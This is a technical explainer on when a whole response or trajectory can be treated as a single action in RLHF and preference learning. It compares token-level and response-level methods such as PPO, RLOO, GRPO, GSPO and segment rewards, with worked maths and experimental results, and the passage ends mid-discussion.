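# When is it valid to treat a whole trajectory as one action in preference learning?

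## What does it mean to treat a whole response as one action?

In preference learning, a person or another model picks the better of two outputs, and training makes outputs like the preferred one more likely. Developers use it to turn language models into assistants and to tune image generators and software agents. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and the researchers trained a language model to write the kind of summary that raters liked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended the method to general requests and introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

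Raters in these projects judge finished outputs, but the models produce those outputs in steps. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A diffusion image generator removes noise from a picture over a series of passes, and an agent alternates between acting and reading the results. The full sequence of steps is called a trajectory. Many training methods treat the whole trajectory as a single action with a single score, as if the model had produced it in one go.

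### One comparison in two framings

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A reads: "Air scatters blue light more than red. Scattered blue light therefore reaches the eye from all directions." Answer B reads: "Air scatters blue light more than red. The sea then reflects that light and colours the sky." A rater picks A.

In the bandit framing, the prompt $x$ is the state, the whole answer $y$ is the action, and the reward is one number, $r(x, y)$. The episode ends when the answer does, so there is no next state. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, where a gambler pulls an arm and gets a payout. Researchers call the problem a contextual bandit when the best arm depends on some context, which here is the prompt. Each possible answer is an arm, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{188}$ possible answers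 of 40 tokens.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review written for statisticians, notes that many RLHF methods simplify the problem by treating a whole response as one action. Some newer methods do this deliberately. *SPPO* (2026), a method for training models on long reasoning problems, treats the entire chain of reasoning as one indivisible action, so each problem involves only one decision.

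The sequential framing describes the same event as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define it, an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor for later rewards. The next state may depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. For text, where the discount factor is normally 1 (no discounting), the pieces are

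$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_{\le t}).$$

The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the usual choice of reward: zero for every token except the end-of-sequence token, which earns the score of the complete answer. This is the token-level MDP. Its transitions are deterministic, meaning that the current state and action fix the next state. All the randomness therefore sits in the policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model, regarded as a rule that gives each action a probability in each state.)

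The policy is the same object in both framings, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In the token-level MDP, answers A and B pass through the same states throughout their shared first sentence and diverge at the second. The bandit framing treats them as two separate arms and does not represent the fact that they begin with the same sentence.

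### From comparisons to a training objective

A rater supplies a choice, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

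Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the probability that $y_w$ is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if $y_w$ scores one point higher and to 95% if it scores three points higher. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs such a score. Developers fit it by making the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the reward model's loss on each pair was

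$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big).$$

The resulting scores are rough. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labelers whose data they had not been trained on.

The same preference model also works when each step has its own reward. The score of a trajectory is then the sum of those rewards, which replaces $r(x, y)$ in the formula. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this form is standard in robotics and other control tasks, where it lets the fitting procedure divide reward among the steps in whatever way best explains the comparisons. A reward model that scores only complete answers can't do this because it doesn't assign rewards to individual steps.

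Training a language model to maximise the reward model's score alone tends to go wrong, because the score is only an approximation and the model can raise it with text that no rater would like. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe the result as a loss of coherence. Developers therefore penalise the model for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before preference training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the form that later work kept:

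$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\Big[ r(x, y) - \beta \big( \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big) \Big].$$

The difference between the two logarithms is the log-ratio. Its average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so this is the KL-penalised objective. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that training has made ten times as likely incurs a penalty of about 0.23 points, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward gained exceeds that.

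### Value, advantage and credit assignment

A reader can tell that B's mistake is in its second sentence, but the rater's choice of A is a label on the whole answer and doesn't show where the mistake is. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of a trajectory caused its good or bad result.

Reinforcement learning approaches the problem with two quantities. The value of a state is the total reward that the policy can expect from there on, and the advantage of an action is how much it raises or lowers that expectation:

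$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k \,\Big|\, s_t\right], \qquad A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - V^\pi(s_t),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $Q^\pi(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and following the policy from then on.

As an invented example with no KL penalty, suppose the model's answers to the sky question score 0.4 on average, which makes the value of the prompt 0.4. After the correct first sentence, the value rises to 0.5. Once B continues with "The sea", most completions will be wrong, and the value falls to −0.2. The finished answer scores −0.3. The changes are +0.1, −0.7 and −0.1, so most of the drop occurs at the words that began the error.

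Those changes add up to −0.7, which is also the final score minus the value of the prompt (−0.3 − 0.4). This is no accident. When transitions are deterministic and the only reward comes at the end, the advantage of each token before the last is the value after it minus the value before it. Everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = r(x, y) - V^\pi(x).$$

The right-hand side is the advantage of the whole answer in the bandit framing, which keeps the total but doesn't divide it among the tokens. The only value left to estimate is that of the prompt, which in *SPPO* is how likely the model is to solve the problem.

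### The hybrid in classical RLHF

Classical RLHF combines treating the whole response as one action with treating each token as an action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes its set-up as a "bandit environment", which presents a prompt, receives a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The optimiser, however, was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works token by token.

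In each round of PPO the model writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each finished answer. A further network, the critic, estimates the value at every token. PPO combines scores and values into an advantage for each token, then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how strongly one round can change the policy. The reward that enters this calculation is

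$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{if } t < T. \end{cases}$$

Each token receives its own share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the entire answer. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call this a contradiction, because developers learn the reward as if for a bandit and then optimise it as if for an MDP.

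Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the token rewards add up to exactly the quantity inside the KL-penalised objective, so PPO optimises the same objective as a method that treats the whole response as one action. Working at the token level changes how the update is estimated, and researchers disagree about whether this is worth the added complexity. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that it is not, because with deterministic transitions and no true reward before the end, the problem reduces to a bandit. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes a similar argument about training on problems with checkable answers, where the state is just a record of past actions and the reward arrives only once the answer is complete.

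*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO's loss has the Bradley-Terry form, with an implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, in place of the reward model's score. The original derivation treats the whole answer as one action.

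### Images and agents

Text is an unusually simple kind of trajectory because nothing outside the model intervenes between the first token and the last. Two other kinds of trajectory matter for preference learning.

A diffusion model starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise in steps, often a few dozen. The state is the current noisy image together with the prompt and the step number, and the action is the move to a slightly cleaner image. A rater sees only the last image. Many samplers (the procedures that run these steps) add a little fresh noise each time, so the same starting point can lead to different images. The sampler's designers chose the distribution of that added noise, so its statistics are known exactly.

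An agent's run consists of turns. In each turn the model produces an output, such as a search query or a command, and a tool, a website or a user replies. According to *Turn-PPO* (2025), these replies break the regular pattern of the token-level MDP, because the state grows by one token at a time within a response, but between responses it gains a whole block of text that the model did not write. *SeeUPO* (2026) also separates what happens within a response from what happens between responses. If the action is a complete response, a single-turn task is a contextual bandit, while a multi-turn task remains an MDP whose transitions depend on the environment.

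| Trajectory | One step | What determines the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Text response | One token | The chosen token alone, which joins the end of the text |
| Diffusion image | One denoising step | The model's prediction and, in many samplers, random noise from a known distribution |
| Agent's run | One turn | The model's output and the reply of a tool, website or user |

The last row strains the phrase "one action". The probability of an agent's trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor,

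$$p(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and the model controls only the first. For text, every factor $P$ equals 1 and drops out. In an agent's run, an airline's website may report that a flight has sold out, and a score for the whole run then reflects the website's reply as well as the agent's choices.

### Three meanings of "valid"

Someone who says it is valid to treat a whole response as one action may mean that doing so leaves the optimum unchanged, gives an unbiased gradient, or makes learning practical. A method can meet one of these standards but not another.

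The two framings have the same optimum when the same policy scores best in both. This is true for text with a single reward at the end, because the two objectives are the same function of the policy; *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* rewrites one objective as the other. The optimum can also stay the same when the rewards differ at every step. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward of each step, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, does not change the best policy, and Rafailov and colleagues rely on this theorem. The added terms cancel along a trajectory except at the two ends. Even when two methods share an optimum, though, one may approach it very slowly or stall before reaching it.

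Unbiasedness concerns the direction of each update. Training follows an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the model's parameters most improves the objective. The estimate is unbiased if it equals the true gradient on average over many samples. The simplest estimator for whole answers, REINFORCE, averages the quantity

$$\big(R(x, y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

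over sampled answers, where $R$ is the score after the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score of earlier answers. It multiplies the gradient of every token in an answer by the same number. A low score for answer B therefore pushes down its correct first sentence along with its false second one. Other samples contain that first sentence in good answers and push it back up, so the errors cancel on average, though any one update may be far off. That scatter is variance, and an estimator can have a great deal of it without being biased. PPO's critic makes the opposite trade. As Ahmadian and colleagues explain, leaning on estimated values of partial answers reduces the variance but introduces bias, because the estimates are imperfect.

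Treating a whole response as one action can reduce the computing power needed for training but increase the amount of data needed. PPO may need four models in memory at once: the one in training, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. A method that scores only whole answers can do without the critic. Whole-trajectory labels are also easier to collect, because it is usually impractical for a person to reward each of an agent's actions, as Kaufmann and colleagues observe. But each label carries little information about the individual steps. If an agent fails after fifty turns, the label records only that the run failed, and a learner may need many more runs to find out which turn caused the failure.

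## In RLHF, does it matter whether the action is a token or the whole response?

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, it doesn't matter whether the action is a token or the whole response, because both give the same update from the same sampled responses. The choice matters when training includes rewards before the end of the response, discounting, a learned critic, or responses from an older version of the model. Most practical systems have at least one of these.

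### Why the plain updates are identical

Since a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, its gradient is a sum as well:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t).$$

REINFORCE for whole responses multiplies this sum by the score $R$. The per-token version multiplies each $g_t$ by the return-to-go $G_t$, the total reward from token $t$ onwards:

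$$\hat g_{\text{whole}} = R \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t, \qquad \hat g_{\text{token}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, g_t.$$

If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, then $G_t = R$ at every token, so the two estimates are equal for each response, not just on average. Subtracting the same baseline from $R$ in both keeps them equal.

In *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, Jang (2026) withdrew an earlier claim that treating each token as an action gives a higher-variance gradient than treating the whole response as one action. Jang now writes that the choice doesn't matter when there is a single terminal reward, and that treating tokens as actions gives lower variance when each token has its own reward.

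The reason is that a reward already received cannot depend on a token the model has yet to choose. The gradient $g_t$ averages to zero over the possible next tokens, because their probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid s_t] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0.$$

Multiplying $g_t$ by an earlier reward therefore adds noise without changing the average. The whole-response estimator includes all of these products, which the per-token estimator leaves out. This already matters a little in classical RLHF, where each token has its own share of the KL penalty. For example, the whole-response estimator multiplies $g_{300}$ by the penalties for tokens 1 to 299.

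He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, use the same fact to defend whole-response scores. Suppose each token has an unobservable true reward, and the response's score is the sum of those rewards. Training on the sum alone still gives an unbiased gradient, because the rewards of earlier tokens act as a baseline. The theorem is correct, but the paper's title is an overstatement, because an unbiased gradient can still be very noisy.

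Discounting breaks the equality in a more harmful way. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the return-to-go becomes $\gamma^{T-t} R$, which gives early tokens less weight. In a 500-token response with $\gamma = 0.99$, the first token gets 0.7% of the last token's weight, even though it may have set the direction of the whole answer. The result is no longer the gradient of the expected score. He et al. also find that a discount can shift weight towards later tokens when it was meant to emphasise earlier ones.

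The third source of difference is the critic. PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which has a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ and with one terminal reward, the advantage of token $t$ is $R - V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline that doesn't depend on the token chosen, so even a bad critic leaves the average gradient correct. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage of every token before the last is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, so the updates for those tokens rely entirely on the critic's predictions. This reliance, called bootstrapping, is the source of PPO's bias. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ mix the two estimates.

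### A two-token example

Let a response consist of two tokens, each either A or B with probability 1/2. The score is 1 if the first token is A and 0 otherwise, so the second token is irrelevant. Each token has its own logit, the number that the logistic function turns into the probability of A. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit is then +1/2 if the model chose A and −1/2 if it chose B. With a baseline of 1/2, the four possible responses give these updates:

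| Response | Score minus baseline | Update to first logit | Update to second logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A | +1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A B | +1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| B A | −1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| B B | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The average is (1/4, 0), which is the true gradient. But the second logit moves up or down by 1/4 every time, so its movement has a variance of 1/16 even though the second token has no effect on the score.

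Treating the tokens as separate actions doesn't remove this noise, because the return-to-go at the second token is still the final score. Knowing that the first token determines the final score does remove it. The true value of the state is 1 after A and 0 after B, and the second token doesn't change that value, so its advantage is zero. With these values, every response gives exactly (1/4, 0).

A critic that has not learned them can keep the model from learning. Suppose it predicts 1/2 everywhere and $\lambda = 0$. The first token then gets an advantage of zero, because the critic's prediction is the same before and after it, and the second token gets the whole ±1/2. The average update is (0, 0), so the model never learns to choose A. At $\lambda = 1$ the same critic would do no harm, since it would supply the baseline of 1/2 used in the table.

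With $n$ irrelevant tokens instead of one, the total variance is $n/16$, against a squared signal of 1/16, so averaging over about $n$ responses reduces the noise to the size of the signal. It is less clear how fast noise grows with length in general. Jang's correction still allows quadratic growth in the worst case, when all the tokens' contributions are positively correlated. But for scores between 0 and 1, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the variance grows at most in proportion to length, provided that the average squared size of each token's gradient stays bounded. This bound covers the pass-or-fail rewards that Jang discusses, so the quadratic case can't arise there.

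### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

Methods that score whole responses differ mainly in their baseline. The simplest baseline is a running average of scores so far in training. It doesn't account for the prompt's difficulty, so a mediocre answer to an easy question can look better than an excellent answer to a hard one.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) generates several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with a baseline, the average score of the others. If one of four answers to a math problem is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, the right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer gets −1/3. The gradient estimate stays unbiased because a response's own score isn't part of its baseline.

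Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the average score of the whole group, including the response itself. In the same example this gives 0.75 and −0.25, RLOO's numbers multiplied by a constant. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, to get about 1.73 and −0.58. This division gives more weight to prompts whose scores vary little, and the variant Dr. GRPO omits it. In both versions, a group contributes nothing if all its responses score the same.

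All these methods give every token in a response the same advantage. They don't need a critic, but they must either sample more responses per prompt or use a cruder baseline.

### The 2024 case against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether RLHF could work without PPO's components. They trained Pythia-6.9B on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), and Llama-7B on HH only. GPT-4, in place of human judges, compared the outputs with reference answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each method won.

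| Method | Action | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with running average | Whole response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | Whole response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The paper's main result is that REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. The 20.3% gain doesn't come from treating the response as one action, because it was measured with the vanilla policy gradient on Llama, which still treats each token as an action and has a learned baseline. Vanilla policy gradient differs from PPO in using $\lambda = 1$ and dropping the clipping (PPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability). Switching from tokens to whole responses after that added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. This is roughly what the identity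 predicts, since the two methods estimate the same gradient with different baselines.

A sweep over $\lambda$ supports the same conclusion. Ahmadian and colleagues ran PPO on Llama with the HH data, setting $\lambda$ to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell with each reduction in $\lambda$, which makes PPO rely more on the critic. But PPO seems to have worked unusually badly in this setting, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient and 47.2 for REINFORCE.

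They attribute these results to the strong starting point. Researchers developed PPO for agents that begin with random behaviour, where a noisy update can wreck the policy. A language model in RLHF has already been through pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and at most positions it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Gradients then vary less, so accepting bias to reduce variance brings little benefit. As support, they report that clipping affected fewer than 5% of cases on average, and that removing it did no harm.

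This argument depends on the setting. The models had a context of 512 tokens, the answers were short, and a reward model gave graded scores. A long mathematical derivation marked pass or fail at the end has many more irrelevant tokens, and its score contains less information.

### When a critic helps

Wei and colleagues ran the most direct test of this question under newer conditions, comparing PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods had the same training objective but estimated advantages differently. The main variable was batch size, the number of responses or agent runs used for each update.

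On short mathematics problems, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. On long tasks in a computer terminal, with a 4-billion-parameter model, PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the two tied at 2,048.

Their explanation separates two properties of a gradient estimate. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the estimate's average and the true gradient, so $c = 1$ means no bias in direction. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance divided by the squared length of the average. For a batch of size $B$, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

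$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}.$$

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't raise the cosine above $c$. A bootstrapping critic lowers $\nu$ and usually lowers $c$ as well, so it helps when $B$ is small and holds training back when $B$ is large. In the two-token example extended to $n$ irrelevant tokens, the noise scale is exactly $n$. Wei and colleagues measured the real quantity in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and found that GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200. (How noise builds up over an agent's many turns is a subject of its own.)

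With large batches, heavily bootstrapped PPO fell behind GRPO in six of seven settings. Lightly bootstrapped PPO mostly matched GRPO or stayed ahead, which fits the earlier finding that high values of $\lambda$ work best. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). At a batch of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time.

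The critic in these experiments was pre-trained and received information hidden from the policy, namely the reference solution in mathematics and the grading tests in the terminal tasks. A developer whose critic is without these advantages should expect weaker results. The terminal results also rest on a single training run per configuration.

Ordinary critics may in fact contribute little within a response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, estimated the true value at intermediate points by having the model finish the same partial answer many times and counting how often it succeeded. These success rates often jumped sharply from one reasoning step to the next, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. Part of the cause lies in the training target, which is the final result $R$ at every token. For predictions $u_1, \dots, u_T$ with mean $m$,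 the critic's total squared error over a response splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t - R)^2 = T\,(m - R)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t - m)^2.$$

The second part penalises any variation within the response. This would not matter with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, because the prediction that minimises the error across all responses is still the true value. In practice, neighbouring states differ by one token and produce almost the same gradient, so many of the critic's training examples are nearly redundant. Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per response. Its error within responses fell by 36% at a point 30% of the way through and by 11% and 21% at two later points, and the trained policies improved at both model sizes tested.

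A flat critic could plausibly also explain why Ahmadian and colleagues saw so little difference between treating each token as an action and treating the whole response as one. If the predicted value hardly changes within a response, then $R - V(s_t)$ is nearly the same for every token, and PPO with $\lambda = 1$ becomes a whole-response method with a baseline that takes a lot of compute.

Researchers disagree about whether better critics are worth pursuing. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes GRPO and RLOO as bandit-style algorithms. It found value pre-training with $\lambda = 1$ insufficient and proposes critics that reason in text before predicting a value. *S3AC* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model learned faster and performed better in the end when the critic's pre-training data came from several policies of different strengths rather than from the initial policy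 alone. Zheng, Lin and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team instead leave critics out in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), because they found it hard, if not impossible, to build reliable ones that scale.

### Why older samples reopen the question

Everything so far assumes that the responses come from the current model. In practice, developers generate a large batch of responses, split it into smaller batches and update the model after each one. From the second update onwards, the responses come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Even at the first update, the responses may not exactly match the current model's probabilities, because the generation and training software compute slightly different values.

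Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by how much more or less probable it has become. For a whole response the correct weight is a product of token ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

PPO and GRPO weight the gradient of token $t$ by $\rho_t$ alone. This corrects for the change in that token's probability, but not for the text before and after it, which still comes from the old model. Once the model has changed, treating each token as an action therefore gives a different update from treating the whole response as one action, even with one terminal reward and no discount. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more probable, every token ratio is 1.01, while the ratio for the whole response is $1.01^{500} \approx 145$.

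GRPO is therefore a hybrid, with an advantage for the whole response and a correction for each token. In the paper that introduced GSPO, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, call this ill-posed and argue that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. GSPO gives all the tokens of a response a single weight, the geometric mean of their ratios:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\right)^{1/T}.$$

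It also clips whole responses instead of single tokens. In the 500-token example, the weight $s$ is 1.01. The root keeps $s$ in a narrow range whatever the response's length, so the clipping limits are tight too, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

In training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GSPO scored higher than GRPO with the same computing power, even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a share of the tokens. The Qwen team takes this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are mostly noise. GSPO's clearest advantage was stability. The model was a mixture of experts, in which each token activates only some of the network's parts, called experts. After a single update, about 10% of the active experts for the same response had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate wildly. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed a workaround that replays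 the old choice of experts.

The practical result is stronger than the theory behind it. The Qwen team objects that a token ratio can't correct anything because it rests on a single sample from each next-token distribution. But a ratio for a whole response rests on only a handful of samples from a far larger set of possibilities. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that GSPO's weight is not correct either, because taking the root removes the property that makes importance sampling unbiased.

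Five months after GSPO, Zheng and colleagues at Qwen gave a more favourable account of token ratios. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with a small $\delta_t$, then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t,$$

and the gradient of the token-level objective approximates that of the whole-response objective. With 500 tokens and $\delta_t = 0.0001$, the left side is 1.051 and the right side 1.050. With $\delta_t = 0.01$, they are 145 and 6. The token-level method is thus valid when the two policies are close, and how close they must be depends on the length of the response. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the limiting case: the two gradients match exactly at the policy that generated the samples. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly derives the whole-response objective's gradient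 in the classical per-action form, with the response's score minus the value of the prompt as the advantage of every token.

The Qwen team's experiments, which took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, are consistent with this account. Plain policy gradient with a token-level correction was the most stable method when samples were fresh, but training on reused samples needed both clipping and replaying expert choices.

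Zhang and colleagues propose a weight between the two extremes, the product of the ratios up to and including token $t$. Later tokens can't affect how the model reached token $t$, so including their ratios adds only variance. If the token ratios are independent and each has variance 0.001, the variance of the full product is $1.001^T - 1$, which is 1.7 for 1,000 tokens and nearly 3,000 for 8,000 tokens. The proof that the shorter product is unbiased requires an advantage that depends only on the text up to token $t$. In their experiments, however, every token receives the score of the finished response, which also depends on text that the old model wrote after token $t$, so the proof doesn't apply.

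Their method, CTPO, nevertheless scored best on competition mathematics with a Python tool. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 51.4%, against 47.7% for GSPO and 43.2% for GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 58.8%, 55.5% and 54.6%. CTPO also loosens the clipping limits for later tokens. Without this loosening, the larger model scored 55.7%, almost the same as with GSPO. At that size, almost all of the gain seems to come from the clipping rule rather than the theoretically better ratio.

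### Units between the token and the response

If single tokens are too fine and whole responses too coarse, a phrase or a group of tokens might work better. *HISPO* (2026) applies this idea to importance ratios, on the grounds that GSPO doesn't distinguish the segments of a long chain of reasoning. Other methods apply it to rewards and advantages. Their reported gains could come from better credit assignment or from a change in the reward itself.

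*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) groups tokens into "macro actions" and runs PPO on the groups. It reports improvements over standard RLHF of up to 30% in summarisation and code generation, 18% in dialogue and 8% in question answering. The method also reached the same performance as standard RLHF 1.7 to 2 times faster. It changes only what PPO treats as an action, so a better reward model can't explain these results.

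The boundaries between groups of tokens don't seem to need any meaning either. *MA-RLHF* (2024) compares rules that end a macro action after a fixed number of tokens, after a random number, at grammatical boundaries, or according to how predictable the text is. All of them beat ordinary PPO on TL;DR, and random lengths did best on relevance, coherence and consistency.

A more likely explanation is that fewer steps mean less bootstrapping. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 100 tokens left, the final score gets a weight of $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.6%, in the current token's advantage, and the critic's predictions supply the rest. Grouping the tokens in fives leaves 20 steps and raises that weight to $0.95^{19}$, about 38%. If this is the main mechanism, macro actions have much the same effect as raising $\lambda$, and most of their benefit should disappear at $\lambda = 1$. Comparing macro actions with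 single-token actions at that setting would be a simple test.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, also change the reward model. They start a new segment wherever the next token is hard to predict, assuming that this marks the start of a new idea. The reward model scores each segment and is trained so that the average score predicts which whole response people preferred, so it needs only ordinary comparisons. PPO then uses the segment scores as rewards, spread evenly over the tokens in each segment. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, corrected for answer length.

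| Starting model | Before training | One reward per response | Reward per token | Reward per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3-mini Instruct | 18.89 | 27.05 | 27.82 | 31.05 |
| Phi3.1-mini | 14.93 | 19.39 | 22.48 | 26.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.31 | 21.20 | 23.84 | 25.11 |

Finer isn't always better. On Phi3-mini, a reward per sentence scored 25.56, below a single reward for the response.

Two hybrid setups help separate the effect of credit assignment from that of the reward model. When Yin and colleagues used the segment reward model only to give the whole response a single score, Phi3-mini reached a win rate of 27.15, almost the same as the 27.05 with an ordinary reward model. The segment reward model was therefore no better at judging finished answers, and the full segment-level method's four-point advantage came from giving rewards during the response. When they instead used an ordinary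 reward model to score segments, the win rate fell to 14.39, below that of the untrained model.

The four-point difference may not come from credit assignment alone, because the segment method also changes what the model is trained to maximise, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The reward model learned from the average of the segment scores, but PPO maximises their sum, which can favour a different response. Yin and colleagues also rescale each segment's reward according to its position in the text. With other ways of rescaling, or none, the win rate was between 17.34 and 20.30, far below that of a single reward per response.

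He and colleagues raise the same doubt about token-level rewards in general: an improvement may come from finer credit or from extra information that the new rewards bring in. The doubt extends to methods that take token rewards from a model trained with DPO. A cleaner test would keep the total reward fixed and change only its distribution. Reward redistribution, the idea behind a 2024 method called RED, comes close to this. It gives each token the change in the reward model's score when that token joins the text:

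$$r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t}).$$

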